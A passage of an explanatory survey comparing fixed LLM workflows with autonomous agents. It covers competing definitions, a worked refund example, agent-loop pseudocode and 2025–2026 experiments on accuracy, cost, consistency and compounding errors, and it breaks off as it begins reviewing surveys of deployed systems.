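# Fixed Workflows and Autonomous Agents in Deployed Language-Model Systems

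## What fixed workflows and autonomous agents are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it can draft a letter or answer a question, but it cannot look up an order, change a file or pay anyone. To build a product that does these things, developers put ordinary software around the model, and they must decide early what will determine the order of the steps. In a fixed workflow, developers write that order in code before the product runs, and the model fills in particular steps. In an agent, the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, and continues until it stops or is interrupted. Many products of 2025 and 2026 mix the two designs, and in some of them the model writes the workflow itself as a program, which is then run.

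### Model calls, tool calls and control flow

A model call is a single exchange in which a program sends the model some text (instructions, the user's request, and any background the developers think useful) and gets text back. If a second call has to build on the first, the program sends the earlier messages again along with the new one.

In a tool call, the model's reply is a request to other software. Developers describe the available tools to the model in advance, and the model names one and supplies the details, for instance "look up order 4417". Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software reads the request, runs the database query or sends the email, and passes the result back to the model as text in the next call. Developers can therefore set up that software to reject a request or hold it until a person approves.

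Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including its branches ("if the order is older than 30 days, refuse"), its loops ("do this for every item") and the conditions under which it stops. Programmers write all of it in software without a language model, but they can leave some of it to a model when the software has one, because the program can prompt the model to choose a branch or decide whether to repeat a loop, then act on the output.

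### Anthropic's definitions and its five patterns

Many later writers start from the definitions in *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in December 2024. *Building effective agents* defines workflows as systems "where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths" and agents as systems "where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". It calls both kinds "agentic systems", so a reader can't tell from the word "agentic" in a product description which design the vendor has built.

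The basic part in either design is what Schluntz and Zhang call an augmented LLM, a model with access to search, tools and some form of memory. They describe five common ways of arranging such models into a workflow:

- Prompt chaining: the output of one model call becomes the input of the next, in a set order, sometimes with a check in code between them. One call writes marketing copy and the next translates it.
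- Routing: a first step sorts the input into a category, and code sends it on to the prompt, tools or model meant for that category.
- Parallelization: several model calls run at once and code combines the results. The calls may cover different parts of a job, or repeat the same job so that the program can take a vote.
- Orchestrator-workers: one model splits the task into subtasks, other model calls carry them out, and the first model puts the results together.
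- Evaluator-optimizer: one model call drafts, another criticises, and the two alternate.

Orchestrator-workers is an odd fit for this list of workflows because the model directs much of the work. In parallelization, the developers specify the subtasks. In orchestrator-workers, the subtasks are, in Anthropic's words, "determined by the orchestrator based on the specific input". In a coding product, for example, the model decides which files to change and what to change in each. The developers fix only the outline of splitting the task, delegating the parts and combining the results.

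The model also has some control in the other patterns, though less. In routing, the model may pick the branch, but only from a list that developers wrote. In evaluator-optimizer, the critic's verdict affects how many rounds run. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) uses a version of that loop that may take up to seven model calls, while a direct answer takes one. So "predefined" is best read as describing what the developers listed beforehand, since the model can still influence what runs.

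The division has lasted all the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches patterns adapted from Anthropic's and explains that in these patterns the system, not the model, decides the order of execution. That is accurate for prompt chaining, but for orchestrator-workers it would be true only of the outline.

### The agent loop

The code behind an agent is short. Schluntz and Zhang write that agents are "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and the loop looks roughly like this:

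```
history = [instructions, task]
turns = 0

repeat:
    if turns = turn limit, or money spent >= budget:
        stop and report "limit reached"

    reply = call_model(history, tools)
    add reply to history

    if reply contains no tool call:
        stop and return reply

    for each tool call in reply:
        if the rules allow it:   result = run the tool
        otherwise:               result = "not permitted"
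        add result to history

    turns = turns + 1
```

An agent's run usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool, because it has finished, has a question for the user or has declined to go on. A run can also end because of an error or because it reaches a limit on turns or spending. Anthropic's kit for building agents sets neither limit by default, according to the company's *How the agent loop works*.

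The same page traces a model fixing failing tests in a program. On the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the two relevant files. On the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. Then it sends a plain text reply and the loop ends. A limit of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit. The loop's code contains nothing specific to tests or files; the model set the order of work, one reply at a time.

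Researchers state the same idea in mathematical notation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the history at step *t* as

h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t)

where each *o* is an observation, each *a* an action and each *r* a reward, meaning a score for how well things are going. A policy π(a_t | h_t) governs the agent's behaviour. It gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything so far. One could describe a fixed workflow in this notation as well, since it also goes from what has happened to a next step. The difference is in what implements the policy. For an LLM agent, Li and colleagues identify it with the model's internal parameters, the billions of numbers that training produced. For a fixed workflow it is mostly code that a person can read.

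### One refund request, three designs

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires staff approval for any above $200. A customer writes that a $90 pair of boots doesn't fit and asks for the money back. The shop has software that can look up an order, pay a refund and send a message. The order went out in two parcels, the first 40 days ago and the one containing the boots 19 days ago, so the record has two delivery dates.

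In a fixed workflow, a first model call labels the message as a refund request and a second extracts the order number and the reason. Ordinary code then looks up the order, compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit and the price with $200, and either pays the refund or queues the case for staff. A last model call writes the reply. The developers chose all of these steps in advance. If they wrote a branch for split orders, which have two delivery dates, or a catch-all that sends strange records to staff, the customer is fine. If they did neither, the code may read the first date and refuse a refund that the shop's rules allow. It will then do the same to every customer with a split order until somebody notices.

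For the agent version, the developers give the model the refund rules in prose and the three tools, then start the loop. The model looks up the order, finds two dates, asks the customer which parcel the boots came in, and pays the refund. It chooses each step after seeing the previous result, so the developers don't need to write a separate branch for split orders. But it can also make mistakes that the fixed code rules out, such as refunding the whole order or paying on day 45 because the customer gave a sympathetic reason. A second run on the same message may go differently.

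OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents* contains working code for a case very like this one. The instructions tell the model to ask about the problem, propose a fix, offer a refund only if the customer is still unhappy, and then find the item's ID and execute the refund. A person wrote this procedure, and it reads like a workflow, but it exists only as text in the model's instructions. The sample's refund function reports success whenever the model calls it, without checking whether anybody proposed a fix first. OpenAI presents the "soft" way in which the model follows such a routine as an advantage, because the model can steer a conversation out of a dead end. That seems right for the conversation, but the advantage is less obvious for a condition on when to offer a refund. *FAOPs* (2026) extends the same arrangement to whole organisations. People write an operating procedure for each job, and one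 generic agent loop carries out any of them.

In the third version, the shop gives the model its refund rules, a description of the tools and the format of incoming requests, and asks it to write a program. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this design under the name "global orchestration". The model chooses the steps by writing a complete workflow before it sees any requests, and the workflow then handles every case without further model calls. Customers would have to fill in a form, since no model would read their letters. Much like the developers' code, the program handles the split order correctly only if the model wrote a branch for it. Otherwise it fails or picks the wrong date.

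Liu and colleagues point out that their step-by-step agent sees both the concrete request and the result of each action, while the model that writes a workflow in advance sees neither. If the agent does better, access to the request may be part of the reason, along with feedback during the run.

A model can also write its workflow once it knows the particular task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the model can write a script for a job the user has just described, and the steps of that script are agents. In a refund system built this way, the script would set the outline, but a subagent looking up the order could still notice the two parcels.

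### Rival definitions

People disagree about which of these systems count as agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, from April 2025, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It excludes simple chatbots, single-turn models and sentiment classifiers because the model doesn't control how the work proceeds. OpenAI also uses "workflow" differently from Anthropic. For OpenAI, a workflow is the sequence of steps that leads to the user's goal, whatever carries it out, so agents perform workflows rather than being an alternative to them. The guide lists refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, since the decision can depend on exceptions and context.

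In *How to think about agent frameworks*, published the same month, Harrison Chase (2025) replied that OpenAI's definition is too vague to be useful. He prefers Anthropic's, though he adds that both companies describe the same loop when they explain how an agent is built. Nearly all the agentic systems that Chase sees in production combine workflows and agents, so he would rather ask how agentic a system is than whether it is an agent. His question is the better one, although he is not neutral, since his company, LangChain, makes a framework for building such combinations.

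The programmer Simon Willison avoided the word "agent" for years, and once collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. In September 2025, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He included the goal to show that the loop has a stopping condition. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because a subagent gets its goal from another model. He rejects the business use of "agent" to mean a software replacement for an employee, because software can't be accountable for what it does. His definition is also far narrower than the old academic one, which Willison (2025) quotes in a separate note and which covers worms, thermostats and countries.

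Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, part of the documentation for a library of agent software, gives up on a yes-or-no answer. It treats agency as a spectrum and awards stars for how far the model's output controls the program:

- no stars if the output has no effect on what runs next
- one if it picks a branch
- two if it picks a tool to run, or determines whether the loop continues
- three if it can start other agents, or if the model acts by writing code

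The page's example is a website that sells surfing trips. Two fixed branches, a search bar and a contact form, cover most visitors, but not one who forgot a passport, may arrive two days late, and wants to know whether they can surf on Tuesday morning with cancellation insurance.

Applied to the refund systems, the four definitions give these results:

| System | Anthropic | OpenAI | Willison | Hugging Face |
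|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call that labels a message, with no effect on what runs next | Not an agentic system | Not an agent | Not an agent | No stars |
| Fixed refund workflow | Workflow | Not an agent | Not an agent | One star, for the routing step |
| Step-by-step refund agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Two stars |
| Refund program that a model wrote in advance | Unclear | Unclear | Not an agent while it runs | Arguably three stars |

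There is little dispute about the first three rows, but the last is harder to classify. Anthropic's definitions distinguish predefined code from direction by a model, and a program that a model wrote beforehand fits both. Anthropic calls its own version a "dynamic workflow". Willison's definition requires a model in the loop, and this program has none once it starts. The program ranks near the top of Hugging Face's scale because the model determined everything in it.

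A scale describes intermediate systems better than a yes-or-no definition does, but a single number still combines several properties. Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at Salesforce, rate the company's own agents on a six-level scale that runs in the opposite direction from Hugging Face's stars. The model reasons freely at level one, and a script controls it at level six. The levels in between add instructions, sources of information, variables and fixed actions, which are different kinds of constraint and needn't be added in that order. Hugging Face's stars don't account for what a system can access, so a model that writes code but can use only a calculator gets more stars than one that runs in a loop and can move money.

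### Four questions to ask of any system

It is more useful to split the matter into four questions and answer each separately.

1. Who wrote the control flow? It may be a developer, a model, or a developer for some parts and a model for others.
2. When did it become fixed? This can happen before release, when a task arrives, or only as each step runs.
3. Which actions may the system take? A refund system might be able to read orders but not pay, or to pay up to $200.
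4. When must a person approve? The possibilities run from never to before every action.

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) sorts systems by whether a model or ordinary code directs them and, on a separate axis, by whether the path is set in advance. In the system that Taparia and colleagues built, people wrote the control flow as a menu of workflow patterns, drawing on Anthropic's, but the path is chosen late. A small trained network picks a pattern, tools and a budget for each question as it comes in. *AgentOrch* differs on both counts, because a model wrote the control flow and the choice was made early.

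Permissions vary independently of both. A developer using Anthropic's kit can limit a model to reading files or let it run any command, without changing the loop. When the software denies a request, the model receives a denial message and typically tries another approach or reports that it is stuck. Claude Code likewise applies the same permission checks to tool calls whether the model works turn by turn or through a script it wrote.

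The sample code in OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents* has two functions that involve money. The one that places an order waits for someone to type "y", but the one that pays a refund runs without approval. Both run in the same kind of loop, with the same model choosing when to call them, and the approval step is only a few lines of code inside one tool. A fixed workflow can therefore pay refunds without approval, and an agent can be made to wait for a person before every payment. OpenAI recommends human oversight for large refunds until developers have more confidence in the agent. "Autonomous" is therefore at least as much about the fourth question as about the first.

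The answers constrain each other a little. A person can approve a whole plan only if it exists before the run, as it does when Claude Code shows the user a script. With a step-by-step agent, the person can approve only the next action. Developers can also set narrower permissions in a fixed workflow, because they know which tools each step needs.

In a mixed system, the answers may differ from part to part. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) describes software for modelling debris flows in which code sets the overall path and agents work only at the points that need judgement. The first two questions therefore have one answer for the overall path and another for the work inside each agent. The paper calls this design an "agentic workflow", a phrase other writers might use for either a fixed workflow or an autonomous agent.

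Safety researchers care about this distinction because people can inspect a fixed workflow's path before it runs, whereas an agent's path can change from run to run. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that what an agent retrieves early affects what it does later. Much safety research also assumes a future made up mainly of either bounded services or agents that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision, and these two futures call for different precautions.

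## Controlled experiments: accuracy, cost and consistency

Several experiments in 2026 compared the accuracy, cost and run-to-run consistency of workflows and agents on the same tasks. The largest is AgentOrch, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026. It compares the workflow that a model writes in advance with the step-by-step agent, both from the refund example. Both get the same task descriptions and tools, and the same program scores them.

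### How AgentOrch scores a run

The tasks are 650 business procedures that people had already automated on Workato, a platform for linking office software such as Slack, Salesforce and Google Sheets. Liu and colleagues had a model describe each procedure in plain language, with the requirements listed out of order so that the tested model has to work out the order itself. They then made 3,220 run variants, about five per procedure, which differ in their inputs and in what happens during the run. A variant may lead down a different branch or supply an empty list to loop over, and 264 deliberately make a tool fail. Everything runs in a simulation, because live runs would send real messages and change real records.

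The correct answer for each variant is whatever the human-written workflow, which Workato calls a recipe, does with it. The main score, orchestration accuracy, is

A = (T + S) / 2

where S is 1 if the run makes the right changes to the records and no others, and 0 otherwise. T is the share of five checks that the run passes: whether it called the right tools the right number of times, called them in the right order, ran them without unexpected failures, supplied the required details, and took the right branches.

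Suppose the recipe for a refund is to look up the purchase, pay the customer and then send a message. An agent that sends the message before paying fails the check on the order of steps. It also fails the execution check, which requires the right order. It passes the other three checks, so T is 0.6, S is 1 and the score is 0.8. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that businesses prescribe the procedure as well as the result, for instance by requiring approval before a payment.

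The scoring penalizes agents for extra look-ups, since a single harmless one can fail four of the five checks. But it also favors agents in one way. An agent that stops halfway gets credit for what it did up to then, while a workflow that fails the validity checks scores zero on every variant of its procedure. Earning some of that partial credit seems to take little ability, as the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 36% as an agent, more than the version fourteen times its size.

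### The gap between agents and model-written workflows

Agents scored higher with every model that Liu and colleagues tested, but the size of the lead varied a great deal:

| Model | Model-written workflow (%) | Agent (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.11 | 50.78 | 40.67 |
| GPT-4o | 28.09 | 50.12 | 22.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.44 | 63.52 | 17.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Thinking | 51.76 | 66.88 | 15.12 |
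| Claude Opus 5 Thinking | 59.88 | 68.41 | 8.53 |

The gap between the agents and the written workflows shrinks by 79% from the top row to the bottom row. The agents improved by about 18 points and the workflows by about 50.

The gap has not narrowed steadily with newer models. When Liu and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of five families, the gap shrank for GPT and Qwen but grew for Gemma (by 6.18 points), Llama (by 4.42) and GLM (by 1.39). In the Gemma and GLM families, both methods improved, but the agents improved more. Larger models didn't reliably narrow the gap either. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, it was 36.33 points at the smallest size and 36.66 at the largest. Letting the model reason at length before it wrote the workflow helped four models and hurt four. The evidence for convergence therefore comes mostly from the two strongest models of 2026.

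The comparison also depends on the choice of score. Liu and colleagues report a stricter score, final accuracy, which counts a run as correct only if it makes the right changes and returns the right closing output, regardless of the order of the steps. On this score, Claude Opus 5 Thinking reached 55.31% as an agent and 32.33% with written workflows, a gap of 22.98 points. The gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 25.74 points, so it has hardly changed even though both methods now score far higher.

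The difference comes largely from the final output. Among the Claude Opus 5 Thinking runs that changed the records correctly, about half of the workflow runs also returned the right output, compared with about three quarters of the agent runs. For a business that needs the job finished, the better guide is probably final accuracy, to which the paper's headline figure of 79% does not apply.

### Why written workflows fail, and what helps

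Workflows lose most of their points because they fail to run. Averaged over 31 models, 70.7% of the workflow runs produced nothing that Liu and colleagues could score, against 0.5% of the agent runs. Average accuracy was 13.8% for workflows and 46.4% for agents. Without the runs that produced nothing to score, workflows average about 47%, level with the agents. That figure overstates their accuracy, since the workflows that ran came disproportionately from stronger models and shorter procedures.

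A model that writes a refund workflow in advance must specify which field of the look-up result holds the refund amount, without having seen such a result. An agent can read the amount from the actual result. Liu and colleagues examined 641 initially invalid workflows that models later repaired. In 84% of them, the program was readable, but a detail of a tool call or a reference to an earlier step was wrong. Ordinary checking software could detect all of these faults before the run.

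Liu and colleagues tested whether the agent's lead comes from seeing the customer's request by showing the request to six models before they wrote their workflows. Average accuracy fell by 0.18 points. The lead must therefore come from seeing results during the run or from deciding only one step at a time, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Three changes to the method narrowed the gap:

- Building the workflow piece by piece, with a program checking each addition, raised accuracy by 9.98 points on average across six models. Llama 3.3 70B gained 24.5 points and Qwen3 4B lost 6.9.
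- Running the finished workflow, showing the model what happened and asking for a new version raised it by an average of 6.18 points across eight models. When the model saw results from only two variants of each procedure, the gain on the others was 6.13 points.
- Training on 3,000 other recipes raised it by an average of 12.18 points across five models.

Three of the models that revised their workflows achieved about three quarters of their gain by correcting validation errors alone, with no trial run. That makes revision inexpensive, and a team could reasonably do it routinely. Microsoft has gone further and converted agent runs into fixed workflows, as a later section describes. Training did not close the gap between workflows and agents either. The best trained model, Qwen3.8 27B, reached 41.96% with written workflows, while the untrained version scored 53.31% as an agent.

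### What 1,000 runs would cost

Agents pay for their accuracy in model calls. On average over three models, Liu and colleagues count 23.2 times as many calls for the agents as for the written workflows. They count these calls per procedure. The model writes one workflow for a procedure, with one call, and that workflow then serves all of its variants, of which there are 3,220 ÷ 650, or about five. The agent starts afresh each time. So the 23.2 calls cover about five runs, which makes roughly 4.7 calls per run, and the ratio depends on how often a business reuses the workflow:

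| Runs of one procedure | Agent's model calls | Calls to write the workflow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4.7 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | about 23 | 1 | 23 |
| 1,000 | about 4,700 | 1 | 4,700 |

Even three rounds of revision would add only three calls to the third column.

Counting calls exaggerates the difference, because the single call that writes a workflow is long. Claude Opus 5 Thinking produced about 1,400 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers charge) for each workflow and about 400 for each run as an agent. By this measure, the agent is cheaper for a procedure that runs once, but its total overtakes the workflow's on the fourth run, and over 1,000 runs it produces nearly 290 times as much text. These figures exclude the text the model reads, which adds to the agent's cost because each call repeats the history.

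The workflows' savings have to be weighed against their additional failures. At AgentOrch's success rates, Claude Opus 5 Thinking would complete about 553 of 1,000 runs correctly as an agent and about 323 with written workflows. A company that pays staff to fix the additional 230 failures could easily spend more on them than on 4,700 model calls. The workflows' failures would at least be easier to find and fix because they repeat, as with the split orders.

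### Workflows written by people

AgentOrch can't show whether agents do better than workflows that developers write, because its human-written recipes define the correct answers and would automatically score 100%. It also includes only tasks that somebody had already turned into a recipe, which leaves out work with no settled procedure. Six of the nine authors work for Workato, which sells workflow automation and has an interest in the view that written workflows are catching up. Their main result, that agents are more accurate, goes against that interest, so it deserves more trust than their optimism about closing the accuracy gap.

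*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed workflows with an agent on 19 tasks from finance, medicine, planning, mathematics and other fields. Over about six weeks, each co-author wrote fixed workflows for one to three tasks, refined them on practice examples and tested them on new ones. The agent had the same tools and model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but only a default prompt.

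The hand-written workflows averaged 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and cost $0.70 per 100 examples. The agent averaged 0.56 and cost $1.66. The workflows won on twelve tasks and the agent on seven, some of them by a hair. These five give an idea of the spread:

| Task | Workflow score | Agent score | Workflow cost per 100 | Agent cost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company finances (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
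| Applying tax rules (RuleArena) | 0.50 | 0.15 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Working with patient records (MedAgentBench) | 0.87 | 0.69 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Serving retail customers (τ-bench) | 0.52 | 0.56 | $4.75 | $7.03 |
| Working out dates (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.84 | 0.93 | $0.28 | $0.99 |

Kumar and colleagues found that the agent often made tool calls that failed because of errors in form or meaning. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors, and the strongest models in AgentOrch are about a year ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1, so the result may not carry over to them. A much simpler method, a single model call with a well-tuned prompt and no tools, matched the agent's average of 0.56, although it was useless on tasks that required access to records.

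The hand-written workflow fixes the order of steps and contains what its developers learned about the task over several weeks. The agent was given neither, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Some of the workflow's lead might disappear if someone wrote the procedure into the agent's instructions.

A master's thesis lends this some support. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) gave one agent twelve wealth-management office tasks, each in a loose version and in a version that specified details such as file locations and formats. The agent generally passed more checks and finished more tasks with the detailed versions, with a modest change in steps and cost. Twelve pairs of tasks is a small sample, but because the agent's loop stayed the same, the design isolates the value of information better than the larger study does.

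Kumar and colleagues also had models write workflows and improve them against practice examples, an approach similar to AgentOrch's revision method. On eight of the tasks, workflows that Gemini 3.1 Pro composed from the human-made tools averaged 0.69, compared with 0.55 for the human-written ones. The 0.69 is somewhat inflated because it takes the best of several attempts on the evaluation examples. On three tasks, the models also found ways to solve the problem in ordinary code, without any model calls. On three mystery and allocation puzzles where they found no such shortcut, the model-written workflows still scored 8 to 13 points higher than the human-written ones. Models evidently write much better workflows when they can test them against many examples than when they can't test them.

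### Two comparisons with conventional automation

Many organisations would be replacing ordinary scripts that use no language model, and two studies compare agents with such scripts. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (November 2026), Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues automated the downloading of mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal, which a doctor had been doing by hand. They wrote a script that operates the portal through a browser, and built an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, to do the same job. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

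| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Documents downloaded wrongly | 5 | 11 |
| Reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Time per patient | 16.07 seconds | 207.21 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Change in accuracy between the rounds | 0.44 points | 3.51 points |

The script did better on every measure. Schulz and colleagues traced its five wrong downloads to a programming error in how it selected part of the page, and saw no more after fixing it. The agent relied on ordinary code to filter the exams by date and type, capture the files and remove duplicates, so it was a mixed system in which the model mainly navigated the site. Schulz and colleagues state that both systems achieved complete downloads for 100% of registered patients, which is hard to reconcile with the five reports that the agent missed.

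The result went the other way in *NeuroPilot*, from August 2026. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPilot*, describe a system that prepares brain scans for research. To find out how much the agent contributed, they replaced it with fixed rules that looked for keywords and header values, and left everything else alone. They compared the two on three jobs:

- In sorting 2,732 series of scans by type, the agent was right 96.3% of the time and the rules 86.4%. After people improved the rules by hand, they reached 88.3%.
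- In choosing the right processing route for 1,720 people's scans, the agent made no mistakes and the rules got 81.0% right. A better set of rules also reached 100%.
- In converting the scans of 1,600 people to a standard format, the agent produced valid data for 94.9% and the rules for 86.6%.

One rule excluded any series labeled "derived", which was sensible in most cases but removed every scan from one study. In another study, hidden characters in the file headers damaged the converted files. Later software skipped those files without reporting an error, and both versions of the system recorded the conversion as successful for every person. The agent's checks after conversion could catch this kind of loss.

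The obvious explanation for the opposite results is that the inputs were stable in one test and varied in the other. The portal was a single website whose layout didn't change during the test, so a script written for it kept working. The brain scans came from many hospitals and studies that used different machines and labelled scans differently, and no one had foreseen all the variations. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't measure whether the agent could adapt.

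But the explanation is only partly right. In *NeuroPilot*, better rules closed the whole gap in routing but only about a fifth of it in sorting, although the inputs varied in both jobs. Routing depends on conditions that people can list, such as whether a scan of a certain kind exists and is long enough to use. Sorting depends on scan labels, which contain whatever the staff at each site typed. How well rules work seems to depend on whether people can list the variations in advance, which is possible even for some quite varied inputs.

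Schulz and colleagues put real effort into their script, which tried four ways to extract a file in turn. Chen and colleagues wrote their rules as a stand-in for the agent they were promoting, and judging by the improved versions, the original rules were probably not very good. Schulz and colleagues used a weak model, and a stronger one might have missed fewer reports, though it would hardly have matched 16 seconds per patient. Neither study ran a convincing test, which would take one task, change the website's layout partway through, and count the hours people spend repairing the script. And since neither baseline contains a language model, the studies don't show whether a developer should choose an agent over a fixed workflow that calls a model at certain steps.

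### Consistency between runs

The agent on the laboratory portal missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and instructions. Schulz and colleagues could not explain the difference. This inconsistency may matter more to a clinic than the average number of missed reports, because the clinic cannot predict when the agent will do badly.

However, more steps do not always bring more variation. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compares a single model call with an agent on matching passages of classical texts to their translations. Over three runs, the single call recovered an average of 93.0% of the matches and the agent 94.0%, with standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.44 points. They differed more in how reliably they produced valid files. The agent returned one for all 40 texts in every run, while the single call did so for 35, 40 and 37, and the missing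 files would have caused problems for any program that needed them.

The agent used a median of nine calls per text, compared with one for the direct method, and cost $2.03 in total instead of $1.16. Adding a second agent as an auditor raised the total to $6.02 and did not improve average recovery. A fixed workflow could probably have achieved the same gain in validity with a few lines of code that check the file and, if it is malformed, call the model again.

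People easily confuse consistency in an agent's results with consistency in the structure of its output. The portal agent varied in which cases it got right. The text-matching agent's scores varied slightly, but its output always had the same structure. A fixed workflow guarantees the order of its steps, but the content of any step that calls a model can still vary from run to run.

### Do errors compound?

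The best-known general argument against long agent runs is that the chance of error compounds with each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and must get all *n* steps right, it succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 0.98 per step, that is 82% over 10 steps and 36% over 50. To reach 82% over 50 steps, the agent would need 0.996 per step, or one fifth as many errors.

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for fixed control flow because ordinary code will run a loop eight times when it should, while a model managing the loop itself may repeat an item, skip one or stop early, and runs that risk at each turn. They argue that retries don't remove the problem because the model also decides whether to retry and when to give up. Better models make fewer errors per step, but the errors still add up on a long enough task, which may be one reason builders limit the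 number of steps in production. The next section discusses these limits.

As evidence, Qi and colleagues present their own agent, which operates a computer through its screen. Code runs the main loop and calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 within it. On OSWorld, a standard test of such agents, it scored 93.5% on browser tasks and 80.0% on tasks that span several applications. The same model running its own loop scored 78.5% and 60.2%, with a limit of 100 steps instead of 15. The differences are large, but the lower scores come from a public leaderboard rather than a matched experiment, and Qi and colleagues designed their agent for these kinds of task. They claim an advantage only where the structure of the work is known beforehand, and accept that open-ended research may suit an autonomous agent better.

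A well-known result from 2024 also favored fixed workflows. Agentless, a system for fixing software bugs, always located the relevant code, drafted repairs and tested them, in that order, and it outperformed the open-source agents of the time. It is now mainly of historical interest because coding products have switched to the agent loop. Qi and colleagues describe the loop as the standard way to build an agent, though they would like to reverse this shift.

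The usual reply to this arithmetic is that an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. For example, an agent that sees a test fail after editing a program can still correct the edit and complete the task. If an agent repairs 80% of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 2% per step to 0.4%, and its chance of success over 50 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Qi and colleagues are right that this only delays the decline, since the same agent would succeed only about 13% of the time over 500 steps. But the delay may be enough for the tasks that people want done.

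AgentOrch provides some evidence on whether errors compound as procedures get longer, although its procedures are short. The agents averaged 45.2% on procedures with one or two tool calls, 47.3% on those with three to five, and 46.6% on longer ones. If errors simply compounded, these scores would have fallen clearly. Scores for the model-written workflows did fall, from 18.8% to 8.3%, as more of the workflows failed to run at all. When a model writes a workflow without seeing the results of its calls, each additional call is another chance to get a detail wrong, and the model cannot correct it later. The argument about compounding therefore applies to model-written workflows at least as much as to agents.

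The main evidence on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. If a task at a model's time horizon takes 500 actions, at most about one action in 700 introduces an error that the agent fails to repair. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), attributed part of the growth to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks, along with better reasoning and tool use.

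Contrary to a common misreading, the time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own, since models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do (METR, 2026). The measurements are also rough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is uncertain partly because, as of January 2026, METR's collection had few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026).

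In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that users can learn little about reliability from a 50% success rate, and that nobody has published the curves for 95% or 99%. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is 2^(−t/H), where *H* is the 50% time horizon. With *H* at 27 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The 99% figure would matter much more than the 50% figure to a shop that pays refunds. The true figures may be lower, because in METR's 2025 data the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, while this formula predicts about three times.

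Such tests may also be unrepresentative of ordinary work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This fits the idea that repair depends on feedback. An agent can learn from a test suite that its program is broken, but much office work provides no such signal, and some actions, such as emailing the wrong customer, can't be undone even if the agent notices the mistake.

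Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress comes from code interpreters, verification and better harnesses, and less from the models. If he is right, METR's results are partly evidence for mixed systems, because a harness that runs the tests after every edit is fixed control flow.

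## Surveys and interviews: what builders say they deploy

Experiments compare designs on set tasks but don't show which ones companies use. Most evidence on that comes from asking the people who build the systems. The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which a team from Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

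### Twenty interviews and 86 deployed systems

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 responses to an online questionnaire. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes and covered how each system works, how the team tests it, and where people are involved. At least three researchers coded each set of notes independently. Fourteen of the 20 systems were in full production and six were in pilot use. They were used for work ranging from insurance claims and human resources to chemical data and software maintenance.

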